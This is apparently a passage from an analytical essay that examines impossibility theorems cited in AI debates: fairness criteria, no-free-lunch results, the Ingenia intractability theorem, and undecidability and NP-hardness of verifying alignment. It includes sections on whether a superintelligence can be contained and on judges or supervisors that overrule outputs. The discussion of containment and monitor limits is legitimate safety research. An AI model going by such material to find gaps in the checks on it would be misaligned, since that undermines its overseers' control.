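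| 20% | 94 points | 0.06 |

At a tolerance of 20%, roughly what Bell and colleagues used on real data, the theorem rules out almost nothing. The comparison is loose, because they tested yes-or-no selections and measured error differently, but it still resolves the apparent contradiction. The approximate theorem is a strong result only for very small tolerances, below those that people might accept in practice.

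A bound like this leaves open how much unfairness is unavoidable. Elzayn and Goldin give an exact answer for scores calibrated for the population as a whole. They add up the violations of the three conditions, giving more weight to scores and outcomes that are common in both groups. The total equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how much a group's share of reoffenders differs from its share of everyone else. If two groups of equal size have base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the first group makes up 62.5% of reoffenders and 41.7% of everyone else, a difference of 0.21. With base rates of 0.35 and 0.30, the difference is 0.06. So for scores with the same mean squared error, the total is between three and four times as large in the first case.

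Kleinberg's exact theorem follows, since the total can be zero only if the error or the difference is zero. The equation implies that halving the mean squared error halves the total, which helps explain why Bell and colleagues found more acceptable combinations at higher PPVs. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments with COMPAS data, methods designed to reduce one kind of violation tended to increase another, and the total rose when they made the score less accurate. Violations in opposite directions cancel out, so a small total doesn't guarantee that each violation is small.

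Matsui Smola and Smola find a similar relation for a different pair of criteria, equal error rates and equal rates of flagging. Consider a tool that flags 70% of people who reoffend and 20% of people who don't, a difference of 50 points. If two groups' base rates differ by 20 points, the gap in flagging rates plus the larger gap in error rates must be at least 20% of 50, or 10 points. If the base rates differ by five points, the minimum is 2.5 points. The criteria conflict in both cases, but many people would accept the smaller conflict.

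### Changing the other assumptions

The theorems also assume a yes-or-no outcome. Elzayn and Goldin show that this matters, with an example that works like predicting exam marks. Marks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the tool's only information is whether each pupil will score above 0.5. It predicts 0.75 for those who will and 0.25 for those who won't. One group makes up 90% of the higher scorers and 10% of the lower scorers, but within each half the two groups have the same spread of marks. The predictions are imperfect and the groups' average marks differ (0.7 and 0.3), yet the predictions are calibrated within each group and balanced between the groups at every mark. Elzayn and Goldin also identify conditions under which the impossibility returns, so whether it holds has to be checked for each numerical prediction.

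Another assumption is that base rates stay the same whatever tool a court or employer adopts. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops this assumption and lets people change their behaviour in response to the rule. For instance, a borrower might be more careful to repay a loan if the lender's rule made repayment more worthwhile. The paper proves that a designer can then choose a rule with equal error rates and equal PPVs, even when the groups face quite different costs. By Chouldechova's identity, an imperfect but useful tool can achieve this only if people's responses make the groups' base rates equal. Whether real borrowers or defendants would respond that strongly is an empirical question.

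## Generalization and the question of which problems the world presents

The fairness theorems depend on base rates, which researchers can at least try to measure. Theorems about learning depend on which problems a learning method will face, a much broader premise. Every trained AI system encounters inputs its developers never tried, so a proof that learning from examples fails in general would cast doubt on efforts to train a safe one. Such proofs exist and are correct, but they cover every mathematically possible problem, and most of those look nothing like a problem anyone has faced.

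### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The best-known proofs of this kind are the no-free-lunch theorems, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s. In these theorems, a learner is any rule that turns labelled examples into predictions about other inputs, and a target function is the correct assignment of labels to inputs.

In one version of the theorem, if every possible target function has equal weight, all learners have the same average error on inputs outside their training examples. For example, suppose a street has three houses, each with or without a dog, which makes eight possible streets. A learner sees the first two houses and predicts the third. The rule Copy predicts that the third house matches the second, and the rule Contrary predicts the opposite.

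| Street | Copy | Contrary |
|---|---|---|
| D D D | right | wrong |
| D D N | wrong | right |
| D N D | wrong | right |
| D N N | right | wrong |
| N D D | right | wrong |
| N D N | wrong | right |
| N N D | wrong | right |
| N N N | right | wrong |

Each rule is right on four streets, and no other rule can do better. Whatever the learner sees at the first two houses, exactly two streets fit, and they differ at the third house, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. The same holds for a million inputs, because half of the functions that fit the examples give an unseen input one label and half give it the other. With two labels, the average error on unseen inputs is therefore always ½, the same as for a coin toss.

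The other version, which doesn't average over functions, is that for every learner there is some problem on which it does badly and another learner does well. This follows from the first version. If a learner's error on unseen inputs averages ½ over all functions, its error must be at least ½ for some function. Suppose that test inputs are drawn uniformly from all possible inputs, and that the learner has seen at most half of the possible inputs. Then each test input has at least a ½ chance of being new to the learner, so the learner's expected error on that function is at least ¼. A learner that ignored the examples and always predicted according to that function would make no mistakes.

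This second version is a worst-case result. It holds under any assumption about which functions are likely, but the function on which a particular learner fails may never occur in practice.

### Are all functions equally likely?

The averaged version supports a pessimistic conclusion about AI only with the added premise that all target functions are equally likely. Suppose that in every situation one of two actions is right, and that developers train a model on the right actions in finitely many situations. If every assignment of right actions to the remaining situations is equally likely, no training method can do better than chance in those situations. The philosopher Ravit Dotan made a similar argument about science in 2021. She concluded that accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis to another, so scientists must also rely on other kinds of values.

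The added premise amounts to believing that a fair coin decided every label, which is a strong belief even though it looks like a modest admission of ignorance. Someone who holds it about which of the 1,000 houses on a street have dogs must be more than 99% certain, before visiting any of them, that between 45% and 55% do. If the first 900 houses all turn out to have dogs, this person must still give the next one an even chance. The premise therefore already assumes that learning is impossible, which is why the conclusion follows.

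People defend the premise with the principle of indifference, which requires equal probabilities for possibilities that one has no reason to tell apart. But the probabilities then depend on how one describes the possibilities, a problem known as Bertrand's paradox. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated it with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. Suppose a learner must predict the size of cubes it has not seen, using two labels, "side up to 1 cm" and "side over 1 cm". Equal weighting gives a new cube a ½ chance of getting the first label. The learner could equally sort the cubes by face area into four groups, with upper limits of 1, 2, 3 and 4 cm², and then the group with the smallest cubes gets ¼. Sorting by volume into eight groups, each 1 cm³ wide, gives the smallest group ⅛. The smallest cubes are the same in all three cases, so the principle gives one claim three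 different probabilities.

A defender of the principle can apply it to only one description, such as side length. This restores consistency, but choosing a description is an assumption about the cubes, and the principle was meant to avoid such assumptions. The objection doesn't apply to the worst-case version of the theorem, which assigns no probabilities to functions.

Wolpert himself doesn't hold the premise. As Wolpert (2020) explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, equal weighting is a tool for comparing learners, and "in no sense" do the theorems advocate it. He puts more weight on a formula from which they follow. In simplified form, a learner's expected success is

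the sum, over all target functions f, of P(f) × (the learner's success on f),

where P(f) is the probability that the world presents f. P(f) depends only on the world and the success on f only on the learner. What matters is how well the two match, which Wolpert calls being "aligned", in a sense unrelated to AI alignment.

Suppose neighbours tend to be alike, so that D D D and N N N each have a probability of 40% and the other six streets share the remaining 20% equally. Copy is then right about 87% of the time and Contrary about 13%. If D N D and N D N are the two common streets instead, the figures swap. The streets are not all equally likely in either case, so the regularity of the real world is not enough to justify a learner. One also has to argue that the world has the kind of regularity that suits that learner.

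Wolpert applies this point to cross-validation, a method that nearly everyone trusts. A researcher holds back part of the data, tests several learners on it and chooses the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation chooses the one that does worst. Averaged over all functions, the two methods perform equally well. Wolpert thinks no scientist would prefer anti-cross-validation, but he says nobody has managed to state formally the assumption about the world that would justify cross-validation. He suggests that comparing the methods function by function might eventually explain the preference, because even with equal averages, one method could win by a wide margin on some functions and never lose by as much on any.

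He has also proved a version that averages over all distributions P(f) rather than over all functions. This version gives every distribution equal weight, and anyone who uses it to reach a sceptical conclusion has to defend that weighting. It therefore only seems to answer the complaint that the real distribution is not uniform, because the objections to weighting all functions equally also apply to weighting all distributions equally.

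### What learning theory can justify

In the theorems, a learner works from data alone. Many standard methods also need a set of candidate functions that the user chooses. For example, a researcher who fits a straight line to measurements has chosen straight lines as the candidates. The method is guaranteed to find a line that is nearly the best, though even the best line may be a poor fit.

Learning theory makes this precise. Suppose there are H candidates and m examples, and the method picks the candidate with the fewest mistakes on the examples. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new inputs exceeds that of the best candidate by no more than

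2 × √( ln(2H/δ) / (2m) ).

With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 4.6 percentage points. The guarantee holds for every target function, and it is a reason to choose the candidate with the fewest mistakes over the one with the most. It doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because all 1,000 candidates might predict poorly, in which case the method would pick one that is nearly the best of them.

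The justification for trusting a prediction depends on the choice of candidate functions, which the user has to defend with knowledge of the specific problem. Someone predicting tides has good reason to choose functions that repeat, but that reason doesn't help in predicting share prices. On this view, the user only needs to show that the candidates suit the problem at hand, not that the problems the world presents are learnable in general.

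The guarantee also assumes that the examples and the new inputs come independently from the same source. Developers of AI systems often can't rely on that, since people use the systems in situations unlike the training data. In those situations, the formula doesn't establish that a system will perform either well or badly.

### The Ingenia theorem

A more recent argument replaces the premise about equal likelihood with one about computing time. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. An intractable problem has no such method, and large cases can quickly become impractical to solve. Proofs of intractability usually depend on an assumption such as P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

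van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, set out to prove that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. She must produce a program, no longer than some limit, that behaves in a human-like way. They call her task AI-by-Learning.

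Van Rooij and colleagues make Dr. Ingenia's task easy in several respects. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her program only has to choose a human-like action slightly more often than chance, and she only has to succeed occasionally. When a situation takes 100 binary digits to describe, for instance, a success rate of one in 10,000 could be enough. Real engineers face harder conditions, so van Rooij and colleagues regard the difficulty of her task as a lower bound on the difficulty of the engineers' task.

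The proof works by reduction. It shows that a fast solution to one problem would give a fast solution to another that is already known to be intractable, in this case Perfect-vs-Chance. The input to Perfect-vs-Chance is a set of random examples, each a binary string with a label of 0 or 1. It is promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases are so far apart.

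Now suppose there were a fast method for AI-by-Learning. One could use it on Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as human behaviour, and run the method on the examples.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

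If a perfect program exists, at least one run of the method will almost certainly produce a program that beats chance. If no short program beats chance, the method cannot produce one. Either way, the procedure is fast and its answer is very probably correct. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist, which is the Ingenia theorem.

van Rooij and colleagues draw large conclusions from it. They argue that any AI system built in the near future will be "at best" a decoy that fails to approximate human behaviour, and that companies are wrong to call human-level AI inevitable. They expect the decoys to look impressive. If someone finds an AI system very human-like, they reply that the person hasn't tested it critically enough. This makes it hard for any observation to count against the conclusion, so nearly everything depends on whether the proof is really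 about human behaviour.

### Guerzhoy's substitution test

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that it is not. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published his objection in 2026.

The problem is in the first step of the procedure, which relabels the strings of Perfect-vs-Chance as human situations. Those strings and their labels need not resemble anything people do. A method that learned very well from human behaviour might fail on them, in which case the procedure would not solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction. The proof reaches a contradiction only because the formal version of AI-by-Learning requires the method to work "regardless of the distribution", meaning on any source of examples that a fast program could generate.

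The proof establishes that no fast method can learn from every such source. As Guerzhoy notes, computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are easy to compute but not learnable. The proof does not establish whether human behaviour is one of these hard cases, just as a proof that no locksmith can quickly open every possible lock would not show that nobody can open a particular lock.

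The objection also undermines the lower bound. Perfect data and a low standard of success make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but her method must work on every source of examples, which makes the task harder, possibly by far more. The difficulty of her task is therefore not a lower bound on the difficulty of the engineer's.

Guerzhoy gives a simple argument that something is wrong with the proof. The proof uses no facts about people, so one can replace "human behaviour" throughout with "the labels of the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. Every step still works, and the conclusion becomes that learning to classify ImageNet pictures is intractable. But researchers trained a network to do this well in 2012. Because ImageNet has a fixed size and intractability is about how difficulty grows, Guerzhoy also gives an example without a fixed size.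 The same kind of substitution would imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is easy for pictures of any size.

The test is also useful for other hybrid arguments. If a proof also rules out something people already do, the proof can't be what supports the conclusion. Yampolskiy's proof about superior intelligence fails this test, since it also rules out control over other people.

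Van Rooij and Guest continue to rely on their theorem in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, which presents it as an established result and does not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. They come closest to answering it in a footnote, where they accept that AI systems may predict human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks" and apply the theorem only to performance across all domains. ImageNet would presumably count as well-circumscribed. Human cognition is broader, which may well make it harder to learn, but the proof doesn't use this difference. It represents situations as strings of digits and has no condition that separates a narrow task from a general one.

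Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least of some part of it that is provably hard to learn. One might use the fact that people can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper. A person could, for example, encrypt messages with a secret random key, and no learner could predict the results from the messages alone. Guerzhoy grants this but doubts that it matters, because the learner fails only for lack of the key. If the training data include the key and the person's working, the task may become easy. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, because a problem that is hopeless for blind search may be learnable by a method whose built-in assumptions suit it. Convolutional networks, for example, suit image recognition because they process every part of a picture in the same way.

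The existence of human beings is also a difficulty for the argument. Guerzhoy observes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) that a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If no tractable process can do that, then either P = NP or something astronomically unlikely happened. One could answer that evolution, unlike Dr. Ingenia, did not work from records of human behaviour. But van Rooij and colleagues mean their result to cover any means of producing the AI, which would include imitating evolution.

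None of this shows that human-like AI is learnable, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it inevitable. The theorem about Perfect-vs-Chance and related problems is still valid. But nobody has yet given an argument that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the hardest of these sources, and without that premise the theorem gives almost no reason to believe the conclusion.

### Random labels and simple functions

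Whether a learning method suits the problems it is used on is partly an empirical matter, and researchers have studied it for the neural networks behind modern AI. In a well-known 2017 experiment, reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten categories and replaced every label with a random one. The networks learned the random labels perfectly but were right on only about 10% of new images, as expected by chance. With the true labels, one of the same networks was right on more than 85% of new images.

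Performance on random labels was at chance, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply, because there was nothing to learn. The success with true labels was harder to explain. Many theoretical guarantees at the time limited the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data, based on how many different labellings the network could fit. A network that can fit only a few labellings is unlikely to fit the training data by luck, but these networks could fit any labelling.

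This makes such guarantees useless here. A guarantee that depends only on the network and the number of examples must give the same figure for true labels and for random ones. With random labels the gap was about 90 percentage points, so a correct guarantee has to allow a gap at least that large in both cases. The guarantee still holds for the network trained on true labels, but it allows that network to be wrong about nine new images in ten, when it was actually wrong about fewer than two in ten. It would have been a mistake to infer from the weak guarantee that the network would generalize badly.

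The guarantee does not determine which of the many possible functions training produces. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using a problem small enough to analyse closely. Each input is a string of seven binary digits and each label is 0 or 1, so there are 128 inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. One can write each function as a list of 128 labels. Most of these lists have no pattern, and fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten digits shorter than the list. If all functions were equally likely, a learner would almost never meet or produce a simple one.

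When Mingard and colleagues set a neural network's parameters at random, before any training, simple functions came up far more often than they would if every function were equally likely. The number of functions grows exponentially with their complexity, but the probability of each one falls at about the same rate, so complex functions don't crowd out simple ones.

The experimenters could also weaken the networks' preference for simple functions by increasing the spread of the random parameters. The networks could still fit their training examples without this preference, so the experimenters could test whether it mattered. Networks with a strong preference generalized well when the target function was simple, but did worse on the same targets as the preference weakened. When the target was complicated, the preference helped little. Wolpert's formula describes this match between learner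 and world, and the experimenters could vary both.

The formula for candidate functions shows how much weaker a bound is when it ignores the preference. If the candidates are all 2¹²⁸ functions and a learner has 64 examples, the formula allows an excess error of about 170 percentage points. Since no error can exceed 100%, the bound rules out nothing, even for a simple target on which a network does well.

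These results come from image classifiers and very small problems, so they are indirect evidence about large language models. A bias toward simple functions helps safety only if the behaviour developers want is simpler, in the sense the bias favours, than the unwanted behaviours that fit the same training data. Nobody has shown this in general, and it could easily be false in particular cases. A sceptic could build a reasonable argument on that possibility, using evidence about which functions networks tend to learn. Counting the functions that fit the data, or the goals a model might acquire, cannot replace that evidence.

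## Computational limits: no general test does not mean no safe system

Nobody can be sure in advance which function training will produce, so developers would like to check the finished system. Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no program can read the code of every possible AI system and correctly report whether it is aligned. Several authors have concluded that nobody can guarantee an AI system's safety, but a developer who wants to check one system doesn't need a method that works on all the others.

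### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that counts down from ten to zero finishes, while one that counts up from ten until it reaches zero does not. Computer scientists call the problem of telling which will happen the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that it is undecidable, which means that no method finishes with the right answer for every program and every input.

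Suppose there were a perfect checker that could predict whether any program finishes or runs for ever. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the answer is "finishes", the program loops for ever, and if the answer is "runs for ever", it stops. Either way the checker is wrong, so it wasn't perfect. The program needs its own code for this, but as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, it can copy the code from the computer's memory.

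In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to nearly every question about what programs do. His theorem applies when the question is about behaviour, meaning which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. It doesn't cover whether a program is under 100 lines long, which is easy to decide because it is a question about the program's text.

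Alignment is a question about behaviour, and a short argument shows why it is undecidable. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, give a version for harm. To find out whether a program T finishes on an input I, write a new program that does two things in order:

1. Run T on I, without letting it affect the outside world.
2. Do something harmful.

The new program goes on to do harm if T finishes, but never reaches that step if T runs forever. A perfect checker for harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If "aligned" means "never does harm", there is no perfect checker for alignment either.

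### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

Alfonseca and colleagues use this theorem to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than the best human minds. Their argument has three premises:

1. No method can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. (Theorem.)
2. Containing an AI system requires a method that blocks it whenever it would harm people and lets it run otherwise. (Normative premise.)
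3. A superintelligence can simulate any program on any input, and its programming language includes at least one harmful operation. (Empirical premise.)
4. Therefore nobody can contain a superintelligence. (Conclusion.)

Under the second premise, a guard fails if it ever blocks a harmless program, not only if it lets a harmful one through. The theorem therefore allows a guard that runs only the programs on an approved list. If everything on the list is harmless, this guard never lets harm through, though it also blocks countless harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that a system under extreme restrictions would be useless, but how useful a system remains under a cautious guard depends on the list. They also infer that in practice we must accept an error rate above zero when deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is true of a general method, but every error could be a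 harmless machine judged harmful.

A more basic problem is that the conclusion has two meanings. It could mean that no single method can contain every possible superintelligence, or that there is some superintelligence that no method can contain. Only the first follows. Similarly, no single shoe size fits everyone, but there could still be a size that fits each person. Alfonseca and colleagues state the first meaning in their text, writing that no single algorithm can solve an arbitrary instance of the problem, but their title suggests the second.

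Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied a month after the paper appeared. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone who reads this program can tell that it is harmless, even though no method can decide this for every program. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Engineers reason about particular programs every day, and they have formally verified an operating system.

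Only an infinite collection of programs can be undecidable. For any single program, either always answering "harmless" or always answering "harmful" is a method that gives the right answer. Sometimes, though, it is impossible to prove which answer is right. Imagine a program that goes through every possible proof from the standard axioms of mathematics and does harm if it finds a proof that 1 = 0. If the axioms are consistent, the program is harmless. But by Kurt Gödel's theorem of 1931, the consistency of consistent axioms of this kind cannot be proved from the axioms themselves, so neither can the program's harmlessness. Such a program takes some effort to construct, and a developer can avoid writing one.

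Alfonseca and colleagues expected the objection that developers could restrict themselves to checkable programs. They answer that restricted programs cannot help with problems as hard as epidemics, poverty and climate change. They use this to support their third premise, that a superintelligence must be able to simulate anything. CSER replies that these problems are not arbitrary and that developers could build a system that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

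The third premise is too weak for the stronger conclusion even if it is true. Suppose a program accepts any other program, runs it in isolation, discards the result and prints "I am not dangerous". It can simulate any program, and nobody can always predict whether it will reach the printing step. But it is harmless, because it does nothing else. This holds even if its programming language contains a harmful operation, since the program never uses it. Harm would be unpredictable in a system that carried out in the world whatever an arbitrary program told it to do.

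The third premise is also true of people. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Yet we can often predict that a particular person will not harm anyone, because people have reasons for the calculations they carry out.

CSER's reply rebuts an argument for impossibility, but it doesn't show that anyone can check a large AI system. The successful examples it gives are programs that people wrote line by line, sometimes with verification in mind, whereas a trained network is a long list of numbers that nobody chose individually. CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a potentially great source of risk.

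### Building systems from parts that are already proved

Melo and colleagues accept that no method can check every possible AI model, and conclude that developers should build alignment into a system's design instead of testing for it afterwards. Developers would start with a few models and operations that provably have the desired property and preserve it when combined. Every finite combination then has the property too, so infinitely many systems don't need to be checked individually.

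One of their examples is a network that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The answer should be between 0 and 1, but the network might produce 1.3. If the developer adds a last step that turns anything above 1 into 1 and anything below 0 into 0, the answer will always be in range, and this can be proved without knowing anything about the network. More generally, a "judge" program can check each output and replace any that fails with one that passes. Every output of the resulting system then passes the check, as long as the network and the judge always finish running.

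The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. It is simple to write a program that checks whether a number is between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises harmful medical advice in every conversation. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. Some judges would also reintroduce the halting problem. If the AI system writes software, for instance, no judge could predict what every piece of software would do. A workable judge would have to reject some harmless software, or approve only software of a kind it can analyse.

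Loops cause a further problem because they may never end. A single pass through an ordinary network takes a fixed number of steps, but a language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker. It might never produce one, so developers impose a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly until it registers a task as complete needs another limit. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

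They also write that once a system is guaranteed to halt, its alignment becomes decidable. This is true if there is a largest possible input, because one could then try every input, but not if inputs can be of any length. For example, a program could read a number n, run another program T for n steps, and misbehave if T has finished by then. It halts on every input, yet it is aligned exactly when T never finishes, so a method for deciding whether any given program of this kind is aligned would solve the halting problem.

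Gumbau Mezquita makes a related objection in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He agrees that exhaustive search can check a fixed finite system, but argues that a useful guarantee must cover every finite configuration of hardware. To rule out such a guarantee, he uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no method can decide, for every statement in a simple logical language, whether it is true in all finite structures. The proof uses a statement that describes a program's complete run and is true in some finite structure only if the program finishes.

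The objection holds for a general method, but here too a particular case may be easy to prove. Programmers can prove that a method correctly sorts lists of every length. Likewise, the step that keeps an answer between 0 and 1 works for a network of any size.

Gumbau Mezquita extends his argument to systems that modify themselves. He proves that, for certain kinds of modification, no method can decide for every program whether the next change will preserve its safety status. He concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. A small example shows that this doesn't follow. Suppose a program is unsafe if it prints 7 or prints nothing, and each modification raises the number it prints by one. The theorem applies, because a program that prints 6 is safe now but will be unsafe after the next change, and no method can identify all such programs.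 But a program that starts by printing 8 will then print 9, 10 and so on, so it is certain never to print 7 even though its behaviour never stops changing.

He also argues that AI supervisors cannot solve the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI system must itself be general and so need its own supervisor. This would be a serious difficulty if the supervisor had to predict everything the system might do, but a supervisor that can overrule the system can be much simpler. For example, the step that corrects 1.3 to 1 is far simpler than the network it controls.

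### How hard is it to verify a neural network?

Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory. Agarwal notes that it does not cover the language models people use, because they work with numbers of finite precision and can take in only a fixed amount of text at once. For these models, whether a model is aligned on every input is decidable in principle, but checking every input is infeasible in practice. A message of 600 characters at eight bits each allows 2⁴⁸⁰⁰ possibilities, while Melo and colleagues suggest about 2⁸⁰ steps as a tractable limit.

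A cleverer method might avoid trying every input. The main evidence that no method is fast for every network is that verifying networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any set of yes-or-no choices meets every requirement in a list. Each requirement, called a clause, mentions three choices and is met if at least one goes the stated way. For a dinner party, a clause might be "invite Ann, or leave out Bob, or invite Carol".

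One can turn any such list into a neural network. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, uses four units for each clause. Each is a ReLU, a common type of unit that adds up its inputs with certain weights and outputs zero if the total is negative. The network's inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. Three of the units each add ⅓ to the output if their part of the clause comes out as stated, and the fourth subtracts any excess over ⅓:

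| Parts of the clause that hold | Three units add | Fourth unit subtracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 2 | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| 3 | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |

So each clause contributes ⅓ if it is met and nothing otherwise. Soltanalian proves that inputs strictly between 0 and 1 never give a higher output than the best choice of 0s and 1s. With 100 clauses, the output reaches 33⅓ if some choice of 0s and 1s meets them all, and otherwise never exceeds 33. Anyone who could quickly check whether a network's output stays at or below 33 could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

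This is a worst-case result. It shows that if 3-SAT has no fast method, then no method is fast on every network, including networks built to encode a hard puzzle. It doesn't show how often training produces such networks.

Soltanalian shows that the hard networks remain hard when their weights are changed slightly at random, so the hardness does not depend on exact coincidences among the weights. He starts from Johan Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard even to distinguish lists whose clauses can all be met from lists where at most nine in ten can. The gap between the two possible outputs then grows with the number of clauses. Once there are 64 clauses, adding random noise of about 0.0005 to each weight leaves the right answer unchanged with a probability of more than 99.9%. However, the noise is added to networks designed to be hard, and Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim about typical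 trained networks.

The difficulty of verification also depends on the kind of network and the property being checked. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), a range of verification problems can be solved quickly when the network only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. Any uncertainty in the weights, however small, makes verification very hard even for the simplest networks.

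Agarwal trained a small network to test these limits. It had two inputs and 32 ReLUs, and its output was supposed to be at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. A fast checking method that never wrongly approves a network certified regions covering up to 49% of the square, but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation that no check can be fast, never wrong and always conclusive. But the experiment shows the limits of one fast method, and a slower one could easily have checked this network exactly. Each ReLU changes its behaviour along one straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, on each of which the output is simple to calculate.

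Larger networks have vastly more pieces, so exact verification soon becomes impractical. According to Agarwal, developers can then accept slow verification for components of moderate size, certify only a limited range of inputs, or accept a small probability of approving a misaligned system.

The last option matters because claims that verification stays hard even with a tolerance for error can be weaker than they seem. *The Alignment Trap* proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as showing that a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution. The paper adds that the result still holds for tolerances below the smallest possible non-zero error rate, but a system can only meet such a tolerance by making no errors at all. If inputs are 100 binary digits long and equally likely, the smallest non-zero rate is about one in 10³⁰, so the theorem does not apply to a developer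 who would accept one failure in a billion.

### The worst system and the worst input

Großmann, who argues that alignment is not solvable, cites many of these results. He grants that some restricted systems and particular alignment properties may be easy to verify, but thinks the results still limit the prospect of a general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use. He defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a guarantee must hold in rare or difficult cases as well as typical ones.

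A safety guarantee does need to cover the worst inputs. A guarantee for an aircraft's control system, for example, would be of little use if it excluded storms. But the hardness theorems are about the worst system that someone could submit for checking. A developer needs a guarantee that covers every input to one system, and can choose a system for which this is feasible. As Alfonseca and colleagues mention, engineers already verify restricted programs for uses such as train scheduling. Großmann's argument is stronger if developers cannot choose, for instance because only large trained networks are capable enough to be useful. That may be true, but the complexity theorems give no evidence for it.

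*NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025) makes a similar mistake. The paper proves that it is NP-complete to check whether the possible meanings of a set of rules can be made consistent. It then concludes that an AI system that responds quickly to complex rules cannot be verifying them completely, and proposes using response time to test companies' claims. But NP-complete problems have many easy instances, so a quick answer may mean that the instance was easy.

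### When an assumption turns out to be false

The reduction from 3-SAT to network verification is fully proved. The conclusion that no fast verification method exists depends on P ≠ NP, the unproved hypothesis that some problems in NP have no fast method. P ≠ NP is a definite mathematical claim, so it can't be true in some cases and false in others, unlike the assumption in Pythagoras's theorem that the triangle lies in a flat plane.

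"Fast" here means polynomial time, the same standard as for tractable problems in the Ingenia theorem. P ≠ NP is compatible with methods that take more than polynomial time but far less than exponential time. For example, with 10,000 yes-or-no choices, trying every combination takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, while a method whose exponent grew like the square root of the number of choices would take 2¹⁰⁰. Gumbau Mezquita overlooks a similar gap when he assumes P ≠ PSPACE, another unproved hypothesis, and concludes that some fixed finite systems have no "sub-exponential" verification procedure, since his assumption excludes only polynomial-time procedures.

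To exclude methods in between, researchers often used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It held that there is some constant c > 0 such that every method for 3-SAT with n choices needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic released proofs, found by AI, that the hypothesis is false. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, the new method takes about

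2^( C × n × log log n / √(log n) )

steps for some constant C. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, which is enough to refute ETH and a stronger version called SETH. OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof for a slightly weaker bound that is still sufficient.

If ETH is false, any theorem of the form "if ETH is true, then this problem is hard" is still a theorem, but it gives no reason to believe that the problem is hard. The problem may still be hard, since an unsound argument can have a true conclusion.

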